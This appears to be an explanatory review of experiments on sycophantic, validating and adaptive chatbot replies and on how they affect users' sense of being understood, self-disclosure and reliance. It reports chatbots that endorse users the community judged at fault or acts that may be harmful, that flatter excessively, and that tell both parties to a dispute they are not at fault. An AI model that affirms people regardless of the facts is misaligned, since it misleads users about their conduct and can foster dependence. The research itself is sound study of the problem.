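# Affirming and adaptive chatbot responses: effects on emotional needs, self-disclosure and reliance

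## What affirming and adaptive responses are, and how their effects are measured

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the first, ELIZA, in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what users typed, and some users felt that it truly understood them and asked for time alone with it (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*). Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can reply fluently on almost any subject. About 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turn to a chatbot for personal support, according to figures cited in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026).

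The replies these people get tend to be kind. They often endorse what the user feels or has done, and they often adapt to the user. Psychologists and computer scientists now run experiments on how such replies affect people, both immediately and over weeks. Their work depends on a few terms that people don't distinguish in everyday speech.

Suppose a user writes: "My friend cancelled dinner at the last minute, for the third time this month. I called her selfish and left our group chat. Was I right?" A chatbot might reply in any of these ways.

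| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Some people would take a third cancellation as disrespect. Others would want to know the reason first. You could write to her now or wait a few days." |
| Emotionally validating | "It's understandable that you felt hurt after three cancellations in a month." |
| Sycophantic | "You were absolutely right. She has shown you no respect, and you did well to leave." |
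| Adapted | "Last week you mentioned that her father was in hospital. Could that explain the cancellations?" |

Affirmation covers any reply that endorses the user's feelings, views, actions or worth, so it includes both the validating and the sycophantic reply. Emotional validation means saying that a feeling is understandable, which leaves open whether the friend is selfish and whether it was wise to leave the chat. The sycophantic reply sides with the user on both questions.

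Sycophancy is affirmation given whether or not the facts warrant it, so a single reply isn't enough to identify it. A chatbot that tells a user "you were right" about a dispute with a friend may simply be correct. The reply is sycophantic if the chatbot would have written much the same to someone who had behaved badly. Researchers therefore need an outside standard for when affirmation is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose posts whose writers had been voted at fault and checked whether chatbots took the writer's side anyway.

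Definitions of sycophancy vary between papers. Earlier researchers mostly looked at agreement with explicit claims, such as a wrong statement about the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues look instead at whether a reply endorses the user's actions, perspective and self-image. A reply can do this while disagreeing with the user's claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a reply that he did nothing wrong contradicts him but tells him what he was hoping to hear. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, use a broader definition based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. They treat replies that protect face excessively as sycophantic, and their measures include hedged advice and emotional validation without criticism. That definition seems too broad for this report, since a reply can comfort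 someone without endorsing a mistake, and comfort and endorsement may well have different effects.

Adaptation means changing replies in response to the particular user. A chatbot can adapt by shifting its stance towards the user's, matching the user's tone or openness, or drawing on memory of earlier conversations. Adapted replies don't have to flatter the user. The reply about the father in hospital gently challenges the user's complaint. The same memory function could also have produced "You told me you never stand up for yourself, so this was a big step", which is both adapted and sycophantic. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, likewise treat personalisation as a separate dimension from whether a reply endorses a fact, a judgement or a feeling.

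### The intimacy process model

Much of the research explains the effect of these replies with the intimacy process model, which the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988 to describe how people become close. The process begins when one person discloses something personal, for instance that a quarrel has left her miserable. The listener responds with words, a show of emotion or a disclosure of his own. If she interprets his response as a sign that he understands, accepts and cares about her, she feels closer to him and becomes readier to disclose more. The cycle then repeats with slightly more trust.

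The speaker's interpretation of the listener's response is called perceived responsiveness. *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) divides it into three parts: understanding (the listener has grasped the speaker's needs, feelings and situation), validating (the speaker is an accepted and valued person) and caring (the listener shows affection and concern). "Validating" here concerns the worth of the person, so it is broader than the emotional validation in the table above. Reis and Shaver held that the speaker's interpretation matters more for closeness than either the disclosure or what the listener actually did, so a well-meant reply that misses the point does little to build closeness.

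Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model with diaries, which students filled in after each conversation of ten minutes or longer. In the larger of their two studies, 89 students recorded 3,955 one-on-one conversations over two weeks. Students felt closer to their partner in conversations where they had disclosed more emotion (a standardised coefficient of 0.37, where 0 means no link). Disclosing facts was not linked to closeness (−0.01). In *The Interpersonal Process Model of Intimacy in Marriage*, Laurenceau, Barrett and Rovine (2005) later had 96 married couples keep a diary for 42 days. They measured perceived responsiveness by asking how much each spouse had felt understood, validated, accepted and cared for. Perceived responsiveness again accounted for part of the link between disclosure and closeness.

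Because the model depends so much on how people interpret a response, it can extend to a listener with no inner life. A chatbot can respond to a disclosure in a way that the user interprets as understanding, and Smith and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that this is enough to make at least some people feel connected. Companion chatbots can also appear to disclose something in return, because developers write personalities and goals for them, though the chatbots have no actual memories or fears to share.

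On their account, a chatbot cannot supply mutuality. It has no needs for the user to attend to, and the user cannot change it in the way that friends change each other. It also does not choose the user, because its attention is unconditional. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants spent 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online, or the companion chatbot Replika. The chatbot conversations had the most positive tone, yet participants found the human partners more responsive and more likeable, so warm wording evidently does not guarantee that people will find a partner responsive. It is less certain how far the result applies to the chatbots of 2026, because weaker systems like the one tested make more clumsy replies.

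### Needs, disclosure and reliance

Experiments on chatbots also examine which emotional needs a conversation meets, drawing on two older lines of psychology. One grew out of research on ostracism and covers four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence. *Autonomic vulnerability to biased perception of social inclusion in borderline personality disorder* defines belonging as the need for pleasant interactions with others, self-esteem as the need to believe that others see us as worthy, control as the need to influence our social environment, and meaningful existence as the need to make some impact on the world, which holds off the fear of death.

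Researchers usually threaten these needs with Cyberball, an online ball game in which the other players stop throwing to the participant. Participants then rate 12 statements, three for each need. One of the statements for belonging, quoted in *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat*, is "I felt like an outsider during the game". In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) found that being left out hurt participants who believed they were playing against a computer about as much as those who believed they were playing against people. This suggests that a machine can lower these ratings, but separate experiments have been needed to test whether one can raise them.

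The other list comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation. *Self-determination theory and the facilitation of intrinsic motivation, social development, and well-being* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) proposes three innate needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy is the feeling of choosing and agreeing with one's own actions, competence is the feeling of being effective, and relatedness is the feeling of connection with others. *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale* defines relatedness as both caring for people and being cared for. A chatbot without needs of its own can offer users only the experience of being cared for.

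Belonging and relatedness are similar, but control and autonomy are different and easy to confuse. Control is influence over other people and what they do. A person who freely decides to apologise to a friend who will not answer has plenty of autonomy but very little control. Control and autonomy also differ from the controllability of an interaction, which is the user's sense of deciding the topic, pace, depth and end of a conversation.

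Self-disclosure is the revealing of personal facts, thoughts or feelings. Some researchers measure it by asking people how willing they would be to tell a chatbot about topics such as their health or marriage. Others examine what people write, using human judges to rate how intimate a message is or software to count particular types of words. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026) used such software to score conversation partners' replies. These measures can disagree, because someone who says he would tell a chatbot anything may then write a short, guarded message. Stated willingness is therefore weak evidence about behaviour, but word counts can also miss a secret revealed in a short, plainly worded sentence.

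Reliance also differs from emotional dependence. Reliance means turning to the chatbot for support or decisions. Someone who consults it after every quarrel relies on it, even if she calmly calls her sister instead when the service is down. Reliance becomes dependence when the chatbot's absence causes distress or when she can no longer control how much she uses it, so hours of use alone can't distinguish the two. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, list distress at separation among the signs of a strong attachment to an AI system, along with seeking it out when upset and finding safety or comfort in it. They mention Replika users who grieved when they could not reach the app.

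### Random assignment, effect sizes and mediation

Surveys of people who already use chatbots cannot easily separate the effects of the replies from existing differences between users. Lonely people may seek out the warmest chatbot, and would then report more loneliness than other people even if it was helping them. Researchers can address this problem by randomly assigning people to an affirming or a neutral chatbot, so that the groups start out alike, on average, in loneliness, mood, talkativeness and everything else. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the replies caused the difference.

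The cause of a difference between groups depends on what the comparison group read. Ibrahim and colleagues compare an affirming chatbot with one that presents several perspectives and takes no side, which isolates the effect of affirmation. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 804 people, the comparison group read a reply that matched the human verdict that the person in the story was in the wrong. The difference between their groups therefore combines the effects of reading "you were right" and reading "you were wrong", and is probably larger than it would be with a neutral comparison.

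Since studies use different rating scales, researchers often convert a difference into Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Take an invented case in which people rate how understood they feel from 1 to 7. The affirming group averages 5.4, the neutral group 4.6, and the standard deviation is 2.0:

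d = (5.4 − 4.6) / 2.0 = 0.4

If people's answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same gap would give a d of 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With a d of 0.4, the groups' scores still overlap heavily. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the affirming group would have the higher score about 61% of the time.

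The size of a standardized effect also depends on which standard deviation is used. Ibrahim and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of single answers when each participant answered once, and by the standard deviation of per-person averages when participants answered repeatedly over several weeks. Averages vary less than single answers, so the same gap in points can produce a somewhat larger standardized effect in the repeated data.

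Neither a difference nor its d reveals how the replies had their effect. Mediation analysis tries to find out by splitting the effect into a part that runs through some measured step, called the mediator, and a part that does not. Staying with the invented case, affirming replies raise the feeling of being understood by 0.8 points; call this a. Among people who received the same kind of reply, those who feel one point more understood are 0.5 points keener to use the chatbot again; call this b. The indirect effect is the product:

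a × b = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

If affirming replies raise the wish to return by 0.6 points in total, and 0.4 of those points come through feeling understood, then feeling understood mediates 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%, of the effect. The other 0.2 points are the direct effect, which is the part that doesn't come through feeling understood.

In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much more inclined people were to take a personal problem to friends and family than to their chatbot. That preference was 0.37 points smaller with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. The indirect effect through feeling understood was 0.22 points, or 59% of the 0.37-point difference. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data well, ran from 0.06 to 0.38, so the effect is probably real but its size is quite uncertain. The corresponding shares were 48% for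 finding the conversations helpful and 34% for positive mood. The three shares add up to 141%, so they cannot be separate parts of one effect. People who feel understood probably also find a conversation helpful and leave it in a better mood.

The weak point in such an analysis is b. Affirming replies were assigned at random, so a is a causal effect, but b may not be, because how understood people felt was not assigned. Those who felt most understood may have arrived in a good mood, which could also make them keener to return. Suppose that mood accounts for half of b in the invented case. Feeling understood then adds only 0.25 points, so the true indirect effect is 0.2 and the true share is 33%, but the analysis would still give 67%.

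Closeness can also affect perceived responsiveness. Laurenceau and colleagues point out that people in their diary studies who already felt close to someone may have seen that person's responses more favorably. In their larger study, disclosure predicted perceived responsiveness with a coefficient of 0.26, and perceived responsiveness predicted closeness with a coefficient of 0.36. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of disclosure on closeness of about 0.09, out of a total effect of 0.31. But the students chose what to disclose and to whom, so even the link between disclosure and perceived responsiveness is only a correlation in these diaries.

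Chatbot experiments can partly isolate the effect of perceived responsiveness. Researchers can randomly assign the topics or wording that should make a chatbot feel responsive, but not the feeling itself, and changing the topics or wording nearly always changes something else as well. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026), 158 people talked with a chatbot about either deep or superficial topics. Deeper topics led people to disclose more, those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. The intimacy process model predicts this sequence, but only the topic was randomly assigned, so the later links are correlations. Telari and colleagues also randomly assigned people to a warm or a matter-of-fact chatbot, and the warm one made them feel closer. This is firmer evidence that the style of the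 replies matters, but it does not isolate perceived responsiveness, because the warm chatbot also seemed more human.

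## How chatbots come to affirm users, and how researchers vary it

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from people's judgments of which of two replies to the same message is better.

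The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which raters compare replies and choose the one they prefer. Developers often use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding, and raters choose the reply that sides with him in 60 of 100 comparisons. The reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Because training keeps pushing the chatbot towards the higher score, the chatbot may end up agreeing far more than 60% of the time.

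*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. Ratings tend to come from single conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that this favours immediate appeal over what serves people in the long run.

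The best-known case of excessive affirmation is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as a sign that the industry now takes the problem seriously. The episode fits the explanation that chatbots learn to affirm users from human ratings, since a company that trains a model for approval can easily make it too affirming. But the withdrawal alone doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

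Yang and colleagues tested the usual explanation on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After fine-tuning, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. On a test of replies to personal questions and disputes, for example, OLMo 3 scored 53% after pre-training, 84% after fine-tuning and 88% after preference training.

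That test uses the broad definition from *Social Sycophancy*, which counts emotional validation and hedged advice as sycophancy. Both rose sharply during fine-tuning, so part of the increase probably reflects models learning to sound supportive. Human ratings may also have had an indirect influence, because much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger models that had gone through preference training. In all three model families, the replies that won comparisons tended to be more sycophantic than those that lost. Preference training therefore seems to reward affirmation, but most of the affirmation in these models was present before that stage.

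### How often chatbots affirm people who ask for advice

Cheng and colleagues measured affirmation in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Besides the 2,000 Reddit disputes, they used 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when one sent documents. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly disapproved of it or did neither. The endorsement rate is the number of replies that endorsed the action divided by the number that either endorsed or disapproved of it.

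Their main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit disputes was 0%, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. For the advice requests, humans endorsed 39% of actions and the models' rate was 48 points higher, which would put it at about 87%. The models endorsed 51% of the Reddit users whom the community had voted at fault, and 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

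The 87% is a share of only the replies that clearly endorsed or disapproved of an action. The median model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The Reddit figure is easier to interpret, although it depends on accepting the community's verdicts. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used judgements from paid online workers instead.

Newer models still affirm users often. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four models 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged at fault, and another 1,000 disputes told from both sides. They tested the models through both the consumer interface, which the public uses, and the application programming interface (API), which software developers and most researchers use. The table shows the share of replies they classed as sycophantic, pooled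 over four measures.

| Model | Through the API | In the consumer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These percentages include emotional validation and softened criticism, so they can't be compared with the endorsement rates in Cheng and colleagues' study. The clearest of the four measures uses the disputes told from both sides and counts how often both parties get the answer "you are not at fault," which is a contradiction. DeepSeek gave contradictory answers in 82.3% of disputes through the API but 43.0% in the consumer interface, while ChatGPT gave them 24 percentage points more often in the consumer interface. Companies add hidden instructions to consumer products, which might explain the differences, but Klem and Peters could not test this. Experiments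 that use the API may therefore give participants a less affirming chatbot than the one they use at home.

Tests that ask a single question also miss sycophancy that develops when a user keeps arguing. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue with eight recent models over five messages. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6-Astra at 27.4%. Of the failures the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy, so rates in everyday use are probably lower.

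Sycophancy also varied by subject in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), where personal conflicts drew more sycophantic replies than conflicts at work. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. Most of the messages concerned economic decisions, so the trend may have been different for affirmation in personal conversations.

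### Ways to change how much a chatbot affirms

To study the effects of affirmation, researchers need chatbots that differ in how much they affirm users and in little else. The simplest method is a system prompt, an instruction, hidden from the user, that the model receives before the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues used one to make GPT-4o agree with users and support their views. They gave all versions of the chatbot the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style.

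A system prompt can easily change more than the researcher intends. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed their eight models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all of them, but the replies also became more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users had said about their feelings. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. If researchers gave such a chatbot to a comparison group, they would not be able to tell whether participants were reacting to the reduced agreement or the reduced sympathy.

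More careful prompt wording can reduce this problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues also asked Gemini for proportionate warmth and recognition of feelings, its sycophantic failures fell to 24.9% and its failures to acknowledge users did not rise. They had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, though, so it may work less well elsewhere.

GPT-4o leans towards affirming users even when not instructed to, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to create their neutral version. GPT-4o first wrote a reply without being told which side to take, and the second call then removed any validating or affirming language. Participants rated the neutral version as less validating. But the second call may well delete "it's understandable that you felt hurt" along with "you were right", so the comparison does not separate emotional validation from endorsement. Editing may also make replies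 shorter or less natural, and only some of the groups received edited replies.

A third method changes the model's internal calculations. While a language model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a type of behaviour. Yang and colleagues did this by giving a model the same question with a sycophantic answer and with a non-sycophantic one, and averaging the difference in activations over 450 questions:

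v = average of (a₊ − a₋)

Here a₊ stands for the activations with the sycophantic answer and a₋ for those with the other one. The result, v, is called a steering vector. During a conversation, the researcher adds a chosen multiple of it to the model's activations:

new activations = a + λv

A positive λ (lambda) strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it, so researchers can adjust its intensity. The same λ affects some models more than others. On 20 test prompts, strong positive steering raised SmolLM3's average sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, but OLMo 3's only from 27.2 to 28.0.

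Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector in a four-week trial, with λ between −1 and +1. They obtained theirs through further training on pairs of contrasting replies. It controlled relationship-seeking, meaning how far the model shows personality and simulated emotion, talks about itself and signals investment in a bond with the user. One advantage of steering is that users find it harder to undo than a prompt. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

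But this vector also changed how affirming the model was. Over the full range Kirk and colleagues tested, from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trial used a narrower range, but participants with a more relationship-seeking chatbot almost certainly had a more sycophantic one as well. The trial can therefore measure the combined effect on people, but not how much of it comes from affirmation. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, far smaller than the leading models.

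### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Researchers also need to check that people notice the difference between two versions of a chatbot. Rehani and colleagues built the Social Sycophancy Scale, a questionnaire, for this purpose. They began with 30 statements drawn from dictionaries and earlier research, and reduced them to eight over successive studies totaling 877 participants. Participants read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else, then rated each statement from 1 to 5. The eight statements fall into three groups, or facets.

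| Facet | What the statements describe | Difference between high and low versions (d) | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's viewpoint, without disagreeing or questioning assumptions | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Obsequiousness | Flattering excessively, being eager to please, trying to win favour | 1.85 | −0.26 |
| Excitement | Seeming enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage | 0.46 | 0.24 |

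In one study, 291 people read conversations with a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The agreeable version averaged 4.09 on the whole scale and the challenging version 2.70, a very large difference (d = 2.32). In a second sample of 295 people, the overall difference was smaller but still large (d = 1.57).

Excitement differed much less, mainly because participants found even the challenging chatbot fairly enthusiastic (3.51, against 3.93 for the agreeable one). Participants trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited. These opposite correlations largely cancel out in the total score, which is another reason to report the facets separately.

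The scale measures how affirming and ingratiating a chatbot seems, which is useful for checking an experiment. It does not quite measure sycophancy, because it does not establish whether the affirmation was warranted.

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models rate 838 conversations, and concluded that automated raters can substitute for human raters. This seems too optimistic for the excitement facet, on which GPT-4 rated the agreeable chatbot 2.16 points higher than the challenging one, while the difference in human ratings was 0.42 points. Automated ratings can be used to tell which version was instructed to be sycophantic, but they exaggerate how different the two versions seem to people.

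### What the comparison group receives

The d of 2.32 also depends on Rehani and colleagues' use of the low version as the comparison. Two of the three statements on uncritical agreement are about whether the chatbot disagreed or questioned assumptions, which they had instructed the low version to do. The difference would probably be smaller against a neutral chatbot.

But neutral replies are hard to write. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because people often read neutral replies as implicitly affirming. Someone who confesses to reading his partner's messages and gets a calm list of considerations may conclude that he did nothing very wrong. If some people in Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral group took the replies as approval, the results would understate the effect of affirmation.

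Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one measures only the effect of extra sycophancy, because the ordinary one already affirms people. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people state which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants then decided after talking to a default chatbot, after talking to a more sycophantic one, or without any chatbot. Although the default chatbot favoured arguments for the user's side, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than having no chatbot did. The more sycophantic version weakened this moderating effect, so people stayed closer to their first inclination than they did with the default chatbot. However, it did not push them detectably further towards that inclination than having no chatbot did (p = 0.34), probably because even flattering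 advice contained useful information.

Kirk and colleagues mostly compare all their relationship-seeking versions with all their relationship-avoiding ones, so a difference could arise because warmth attracts people, because coldness puts them off, or both. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28, which is already on the warm side. The change from a cold version to a warm one is therefore larger than most people would experience if their usual chatbot became somewhat friendlier.

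## How affirming replies make people feel understood, and which needs that meets

Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold chatbots doesn't show whether warmth attracts people or coldness puts them off. The first experiment by Telari and colleagues helps to distinguish these explanations because it included a version in between. They had 163 people in Italy text with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. Hidden instructions made the "relational" version warm, empathetic and human-like. The non-relational version kept to facts and tasks and avoided emotional language. The default version used the model's standard settings.

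People felt closer to the relational chatbot than to the other two, and found it more empathetic and more human-like. The default chatbot scored about the same as the factual one, according to *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026), a news report that quotes Telari. Warmth therefore seems to account for most of the difference. But with only about 54 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation between the default and factual chatbots, so coldness may also have put people off a little.

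The default chatbot may not have done better because users gave it little to endorse. Ordinary chatbots endorse much of what users say they have done, but an eight-minute chat on any topic may not include a quarrel or a decision, as when someone asks for a film recommendation. Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have also become warmer over time, so a default version might do better now.

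Telari and colleagues dropped the default version for their experiment on deep and superficial topics, which had 158 participants. They adapted the deep questions from the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers become close quickly by answering increasingly personal questions. The chatbot's style mattered more than the topic. Deep questions increased closeness only indirectly, by leading people to disclose more and then to see the chatbot as more responsive, as the intimacy process model predicts.

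A deep question gives a chatbot an opportunity to make someone feel understood, but whether it does so depends on its reply. Suppose a chatbot asks about a treasured memory and a woman describes her grandfather teaching her to swim. A reply that picks up on how safe she felt with him gives her a reason to think the chatbot has grasped the point of the story, while a factual reply about the health benefits of swimming does not.

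In both experiments, participants were mostly young adults and had only one conversation. Neither experiment tested whether agreeing with users has the same effect as being warm to them.

### Belonging and meaningful existence

In the first experiment, participants also rated how well the conversation had met their basic psychological needs. The relational chatbot raised ratings of belonging and meaningful existence, but Dolan mentions no rise in control or self-esteem. The evidence that a warm chatbot meets emotional needs therefore covers only two of the four needs that researchers measure in studies of ostracism.

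There are plausible reasons for this split. Warm replies resemble how people are treated when others include them, which should help belonging. Replies that respond to what someone has just written also give that person some sense of being noticed, which is part of meaningful existence. Control means influence over other people, and a chatbot that is warm to everyone offers little of it. Empathy may not do much for self-esteem either. "That sounds exhausting" is a kind reply to a man who has had a bad week, but it doesn't address his worth. These explanations are guesses, though, and an experiment of this size could have missed modest gains in control or self-esteem.

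The increases are also relative to people who talked with the other versions. The experiment did not first threaten participants' needs, as studies using Cyberball do, so it cannot show whether a chatbot restores belonging in someone who has just lost it. *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (De Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020) is better suited to that question because its participants were excluded on social media before some of them talked about it with an empathetic chatbot. But the study's outcome was mood, which can improve even when a person still feels just as excluded.

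The rise in meaningful existence may be the more fragile of the two. Li, who led a comparison of chatbots with human texting partners, argues that people feel they matter when they give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot needs no support. In that comparison, texting with a stranger eased loneliness more than texting with the chatbot did (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). Eight minutes of attention may be enough to make someone feel noticed, but being needed by another person probably takes longer.

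### The support people want and the support they get

To study which kinds of support people look for when they need advice, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 American adults to describe a personal situation. Half of them, chosen at random, named someone they would normally talk to about it and rated how important four kinds of support would be from that person. The other half rated how important the same four kinds would be from an AI chatbot.

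In a separate experiment, 391 people discussed a situation of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, then rated how much of each kind of support they had received. The table gives the difference in each experiment as Cohen's d.

| Kind of support | What it consists of | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from the sycophantic chatbot than from the neutral one |
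|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem | Validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty | Confidence and clarity about next steps | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational | Practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 (no clear difference) | 0.07 (no clear difference) |

The sycophantic chatbot's advantage in ratings was largest for emotional and esteem support, the kinds people mainly want from those close to them. The effects were medium-sized. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked with the sycophantic chatbot would rate esteem support higher about 70% of the time. How often participants already used AI made no detectable difference to these ratings.

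Ibrahim and colleagues compared two chatbots in the second experiment, and found that affirmation moves a chatbot towards the kind of support people associate with friends. Nobody in that experiment talked with a friend, so the table doesn't show that an affirming chatbot supports people as well as a friend does. The two columns also come from different questions, one about what people want and the other about what they received, so we can't subtract one from the other to find how much of the gap remains.

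Participants did not rate the neutral chatbot any higher for informational support, even though such support includes new perspectives and the neutral chatbot presented several. People may be bad at noticing that a view is missing when nobody has shown it to them. For example, a man who asks whether to stop lending his brother money can finish the conversation with a clear plan without realizing that he has heard only one side.

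These experiments also fill a gap that Telari and colleagues left. Both chatbots had the same instructions on tone, yet people felt more supported by the one that agreed with them, so a friendly tone doesn't fully explain the difference. Part of the difference in emotional support may still come from sentences such as "anyone would be hurt by that". A chatbot can say these without taking sides, but editing probably removed them from the neutral replies.

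Esteem support also differs from self-esteem, which is a rating of oneself rather than of the chatbot. A woman can agree that the chatbot recognised her strengths and still think no better of herself, perhaps because she suspects that it praises everyone. A warm chatbot could therefore do little for self-esteem despite the high esteem-support ratings.

### Supportive replies from people and from machines

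The affirming version of the chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments made participants feel understood even though they knew it was an AI system. They might have felt more understood if they had believed the same words came from a person. *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (Folk, Yu and Dunn, 2024) reports two experiments, with 801 participants in total, that tried to separate the effect of the replies' style from that of the partner's identity. Participants shared good news with a partner they believed to be either a human or a chatbot, and the partner responded in a supportive or less supportive way. The style of the replies affected how participants felt afterwards, but whether they believed the partner was human made no detectable difference.

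In another experiment, 201 people had either a supportive conversation with ChatGPT or a conversation with a less supportive human. Those who talked with ChatGPT felt more social connection. Because the human was less supportive, the result doesn't show that chatbots are better company than people in general. But people often face a similar choice, such as when they have good news late at night and could share it with an enthusiastic chatbot or with a friend who is too tired to say much.

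Good news may also be the easiest thing for a chatbot to respond to well. Someone who has just passed a driving test mostly wants enthusiasm, which a chatbot can express in words. Someone in distress may care more about whether the listener has ever felt anything similar. *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (Meng and Dai, 2021) tested whether a supportive chatbot should also talk about itself when people are stressed. A chatbot that talked about itself but offered no emotional support reduced stress less than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all.

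When people support each other, talking about their own experiences often helps. A nervous learner driver who hears "I failed my test three times" knows she isn't alone. A chatbot has never taken a driving test, so the same sentence from it may simply move the conversation away from her. Similarly, in a final experiment with 401 people, Folk and colleagues found that the benefits of talking with a chatbot instead of a human may shrink when the chatbot claims to be too human. Both experiments suggest that supportive attention works even when people know it comes from a machine, but that claims about the machine's own life can do harm. Meng and Dai's work predates ChatGPT, so its chatbot was probably less convincing than current ones, though current chatbots also have no personal experiences to share.

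### What the label "AI" takes away

Kleinert and colleagues, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested the effect of identity more directly by presenting the same text under different labels. They recruited 492 students aged 18 to 35 through German universities. Each student wrote answers to eight questions and, after each answer, read a partner's answer to the same question. The questions were either small talk or "deep talk", such as a question about one's most treasured memory. At the end, students chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

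Participants had no live partner. Students in a laboratory had written some of the partner's answers in advance, and Kleinert and colleagues had generated the rest by asking PaLM 2, a Google language model, to answer as six fictional 25-year-old students. Because the answers were fixed, the AI in this experiment could not affirm or adapt to anything a participant disclosed. Any closeness it created must have come from what it wrote about its invented characters.

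The table shows average closeness after deep talk. The figures for the AI label follow from the overall averages that Kleinert and colleagues report.

| Author of the answers | Students believed the partner was human | Students believed the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.48 | About 3.7 |
| Humans | 3.85 | About 3.7 |

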